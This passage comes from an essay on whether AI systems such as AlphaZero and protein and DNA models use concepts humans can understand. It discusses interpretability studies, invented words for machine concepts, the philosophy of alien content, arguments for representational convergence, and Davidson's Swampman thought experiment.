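However, we can learn very little from the rules and the objective about the concepts a program uses to choose a move. The bishop's move to g5 could be an example of provoking a weakness, preparing a sacrifice or restricting the opponent. All of these help to win, so knowing the objective doesn't help us choose between them. The grandmasters could suggest such descriptions because they had spent their lives playing chess. Someone who knew only the rules would understand what AlphaZero was trying to do, but would probably have no idea what the concept was.

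Most systems also have a less helpful objective. Protein models such as ESM-2 learn by predicting missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Researchers know this objective exactly, but it isn't defined in terms of what proteins do. The model can still learn about their function indirectly, because evolution has mostly preserved sequences that work.

In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2 and found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. Other features were coherent but didn't match anything in the database of known concepts. Researchers studying Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from every domain of life, found features for the boundaries between parts of genes and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes.

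Biologists' terms fit many of these features even though the training data contained no writing by biologists, presumably because the models and the biologists both learned from the same living things. A feature that matches no known concept could reflect undiscovered biology or be an artifact of the method, and laboratory experiments can help determine which. It is much harder to say what either model believes. A protein model only fills in sequences, so its behavior doesn't show whether it believes that a protein binds to a molecule or only assigns one sequence a higher probability than another.

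### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

An alien concept is one that a network uses but that people can't express in existing human terms. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reserve the term for concepts that people can't understand even with effort and good explanations. They point out that interpretability research could not succeed if most of a network's important concepts were like this.

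Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that people can understand what is important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable kind, using memory aids and other tools and taking as long as they need. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to that behaviour, and in its weak form, most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguments, and leave it to others to define which intelligences it covers.

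They compare the idea to a well-known result about computers, that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. This comparison seems to show less than an optimist needs. Someone with enough time could simulate AlphaZero perfectly by doing all its arithmetic with pencil and paper, arrive at its move, and still not know why the move was good.

The conjecture also depends on what counts as understanding. Suppose the best description of a feature is a list of 10,000 conditions, each easy to understand. A person could check any case against the list, but she couldn't keep it all in mind or use it to think about new cases. A strong optimist might say she understands the feature, while a pessimist could accept the same facts and say she doesn't.

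"Most" is also hard to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring it by the share of variance explained, but Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggest that an explanation could account for 90% of the variance and still miss what matters. The AlphaZero studies give some support to optimists, since people learned at least a few of its unfamiliar concepts, but the studies can't show how many of its concepts nobody could learn.

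### Inventing new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe AlphaZero's chess concepts as alien but learnable. They think researchers should invent words for such concepts, because an existing word makes people expect a familiar concept. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found that the activity of a single unit in a network correlated with whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers came to call this unit the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept sentiment_M, with M for "machine", to remind people that it probably differs from what we mean by sentiment.

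Researchers have also tried giving language models new words. They add a word to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They made words for human concepts of response length and variety, and one, good_M, for the model's own concept of a good response. A user can put good_M in a prompt like any other word and see what the model writes.

One objection is that we can describe any new concept with existing words if we use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but say it would make communication very clumsy. If we had to describe a house each time we wanted to mention one, we could hardly form words such as "houseboat". This is a good reason to invent words, but it doesn't support the claim in their title that we can't understand AI without new ones. That claim would require a concept that no description could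 convey.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a word for a concept is different from understanding it. Someone can type good_M into a prompt and get useful results without knowing what the word means. To find out, she has to study examples of what the model writes, and she may still identify the wrong property.

### Alien contents and what fixes them

Philosophers of language make a similar distinction between using a word and having its meaning. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine an AI system that looks for the reason people in a community are dying younger. It searches medical records, weather data, traffic and much else, and picks out a group of hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. These may have something in common that we have no word for and that doesn't fit categories of ours such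 as disease or violence.

We could introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "has whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever think this is too easy. We could then talk about the feature, but we would learn nothing more about it, just as we could define a word to mean whatever some Greek sentence means without knowing Greek. We want "gloobish" to mean the same as the system's own signal, but we don't know how to bring that about unless we know what gives the signal its meaning.

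They call a theory of this kind metasemantics. For human names, one such theory is that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because he is at the start of a chain of uses that leads to ours. They suggest that the facts that fix meaning may be very different for AI systems. A language model's sentence "Snow is white" might get its meaning partly from how a program selected and stored web pages for the training data. The sentence might then not mean what it means in English, even though it looks like English.

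If almost any fact could fix meaning, we could ascribe contents to anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man who claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, the man replies that rocks work differently, and that crystals in the upper left corner give this rock its message. To rule this out, Cappelen and Dever ask what contents are for. In people, contents help explain actions and let us judge whether someone has reasoned well. The rock's crystals do nothing similar. But ascribing unfamiliar contents to an AI system that guides an economy might help us judge how well it was using what it had learned.

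Cappelen and Dever think Davidson's method could fail even for a system that was obviously sorting things into categories, because we might have no matching categories. We would then have recognized an intelligent activity without being able to translate it. But they still need a core that we share with the system, namely the job that contents do. If we don't share that, they suggest looking for a more general similarity, and they allow that we might eventually have to stop talking about contents. They require much less agreement than Davidson did, though an interpreter who knows only that a system has contents doesn't yet know what any of them are.

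Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic in practice. Current systems sort images, tumours and loan applications because we built them to, so they call these systems "fundamentally different, but not alien". When translation fails, we may also be able to find a content of our own that does a similar job. Someone who says "ouch" expresses her pain without describing it, but we lose little by treating her as if she had said "I am in pain". Similarly, a chess coach could approximate one of AlphaZero's concepts by telling a student to "provoke a weakness before developing the bishop". That isn't exactly AlphaZero's concept, but it would help the student find some of the same moves.

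### The case for convergence

Very different minds might also arrive at similar concepts independently. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that we could probably talk to intelligent aliens, because every intelligence has limited time, space and materials. He thought these limits would force it to economize, which would lead it to represent things like objects, causes and goals.

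Minsky also thought that simple useful ideas are rare. He described a search through the simplest possible computing machines. Most either stopped or repeated themselves forever, and the few that did something more interesting were doing a kind of counting. An alien that looked for simple procedures would therefore probably find arithmetic too, since nothing very similar to arithmetic is as simple.

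AlphaZero partly supports Minsky's argument, since it came to represent things like threats and king safety without learning from human games. But the argument gives the most reason to expect similar ideas where limits are similar, and AlphaZero's limits differ from ours. It can examine far more positions than a person, it doesn't get tired, and it learned to play against an opponent as strong as itself. Schut and colleagues suggest that these differences help explain why grandmasters choose safer or simpler moves. Minsky's argument can therefore predict both the concepts AlphaZero shares with people and the ones unfamiliar to us.

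Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a more recent case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argued that as networks improve, their representations are becoming more alike and approaching a shared statistical model of reality. To compare an image model with a language model, they used pictures with captions. For each picture, they found which other pictures the image model represented as most similar to it, and which other captions the language model represented as most similar to its caption, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models tended to overlap more with image models.

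The highest overlap was only about 0.16, however, where 1 would be complete agreement. If each list contains ten items, the models' lists share between one and two on average. That is well above chance, since two random lists drawn from about 1,000 pictures would share about 0.1 items on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score indicates strong agreement with a lot of noise or mostly disagreement.

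Later tests have weakened the case. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić reported in 2026 that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence on measures of overall structure disappeared, though image and language models still agreed significantly on which items were close to each other. In the same year, Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that this agreement fell considerably when they used millions of items instead of about a thousand. Two models may match a photograph of a dog to the same item in a small set because it contains few other dogs. When there are thousands of dogs, the models often match it to different ones, which suggests that the structure they share is fairly coarse.

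Even that agreement might come from human inheritance. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so an image model and a language model could resemble each other because both learned from what people notice. The AlphaZero and protein studies are better evidence because human descriptions did not determine the selection of their training data in the same way. However, both studies cover narrow subjects.

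Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to grow as systems surpass us, since we don't yet know how to do what they will do. They may be right about the concepts responsible for superhuman performance. Their argument gives less reason to expect a system to lose more basic concepts, and an interpreter could still start from those.

### Swampman and the role of history

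Davidson thought that resembling us now might not be enough for a system to have thoughts. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagines lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles about radical interpretation. Davidson says that it can't recognize his friends because it has never met them, and that it can't mean anything by "house" because it never learned the word in the presence of houses. He concludes that it has no thoughts at all.

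This conclusion is awkward for an interpretationist, because everyone who met Swampman would find him easy to interpret. It fits Dretske's view better, since he held that what a state indicated during learning determines its content, and Swampman hasn't learned anything.

A network could be like Swampman. AlphaZero's training starts with random weights, and by coincidence these could be exactly the weights that training would otherwise have produced. (An ordinary copy of AlphaZero is different, because its weights come from the original's training.) The untrained network would play the same moves as the trained one, researchers who probed it would get the same results, and grandmasters could learn the same ideas from it. The missing history makes no difference to someone who wants to predict the program's moves or learn from it, and it seems reasonable to ascribe the same chess concepts to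 the untrained network as to the trained one.

History can matter more when a signal's use and the information it carries are compatible with several contents. The signal from the device beside the window might mean rain or just falling water. If the device learned to signal in a place without sprinklers, its signal is plausibly a mistake when a sprinkler sets it off today. It is harder to see what would make the signal a mistake if the device came together by chance this morning.

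It is less clear whether a training history would be enough for Davidson. In *Turing's Test* (1990), he objects to Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine can think by holding a typed conversation with it, because the interrogator sees only words. She knows what they would mean if a person had written them, but she can't tell whether the machine connects them with anything. To find out, she would have to watch it deal with things that she can observe too.

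By this standard, a model that has learned only from text has the wrong kind of history, or at least an indirect one, because it is connected to ice only through people who have seen ice. AlphaZero meets the standard better, because a chess position in a computer is a real chess position rather than a description of one, so AlphaZero doesn't need a camera to be in contact with its subject. Protein models fall in between, because they receive a protein's actual sequence but never the folded molecule.

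In his later work, Davidson also required a second creature that responds to the same things, because he thought a thinker needs others to get the idea of being wrong. AlphaZero learned only by playing itself. The results of its games corrected its estimates, but the training procedure set the standard of correctness, as it did for the network that learned modular addition. AlphaZero's history may therefore be enough to give its states contents about chess, but not enough for thought in Davidson's sense.

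Researchers can vary a network's history, which nobody could do with Davidson's own history. They could train one network on ordinary chess and another on chess without castling, a move that takes the king to safety. They could then give both networks the same positions, in which neither side could castle anyway, and compare the features that track king safety. If the features responded in the same way and had the same effects on play, a philosopher who thinks that content depends on history could still say that they stood for different things, but she would have to add that the difference didn't affect any move in those positions.
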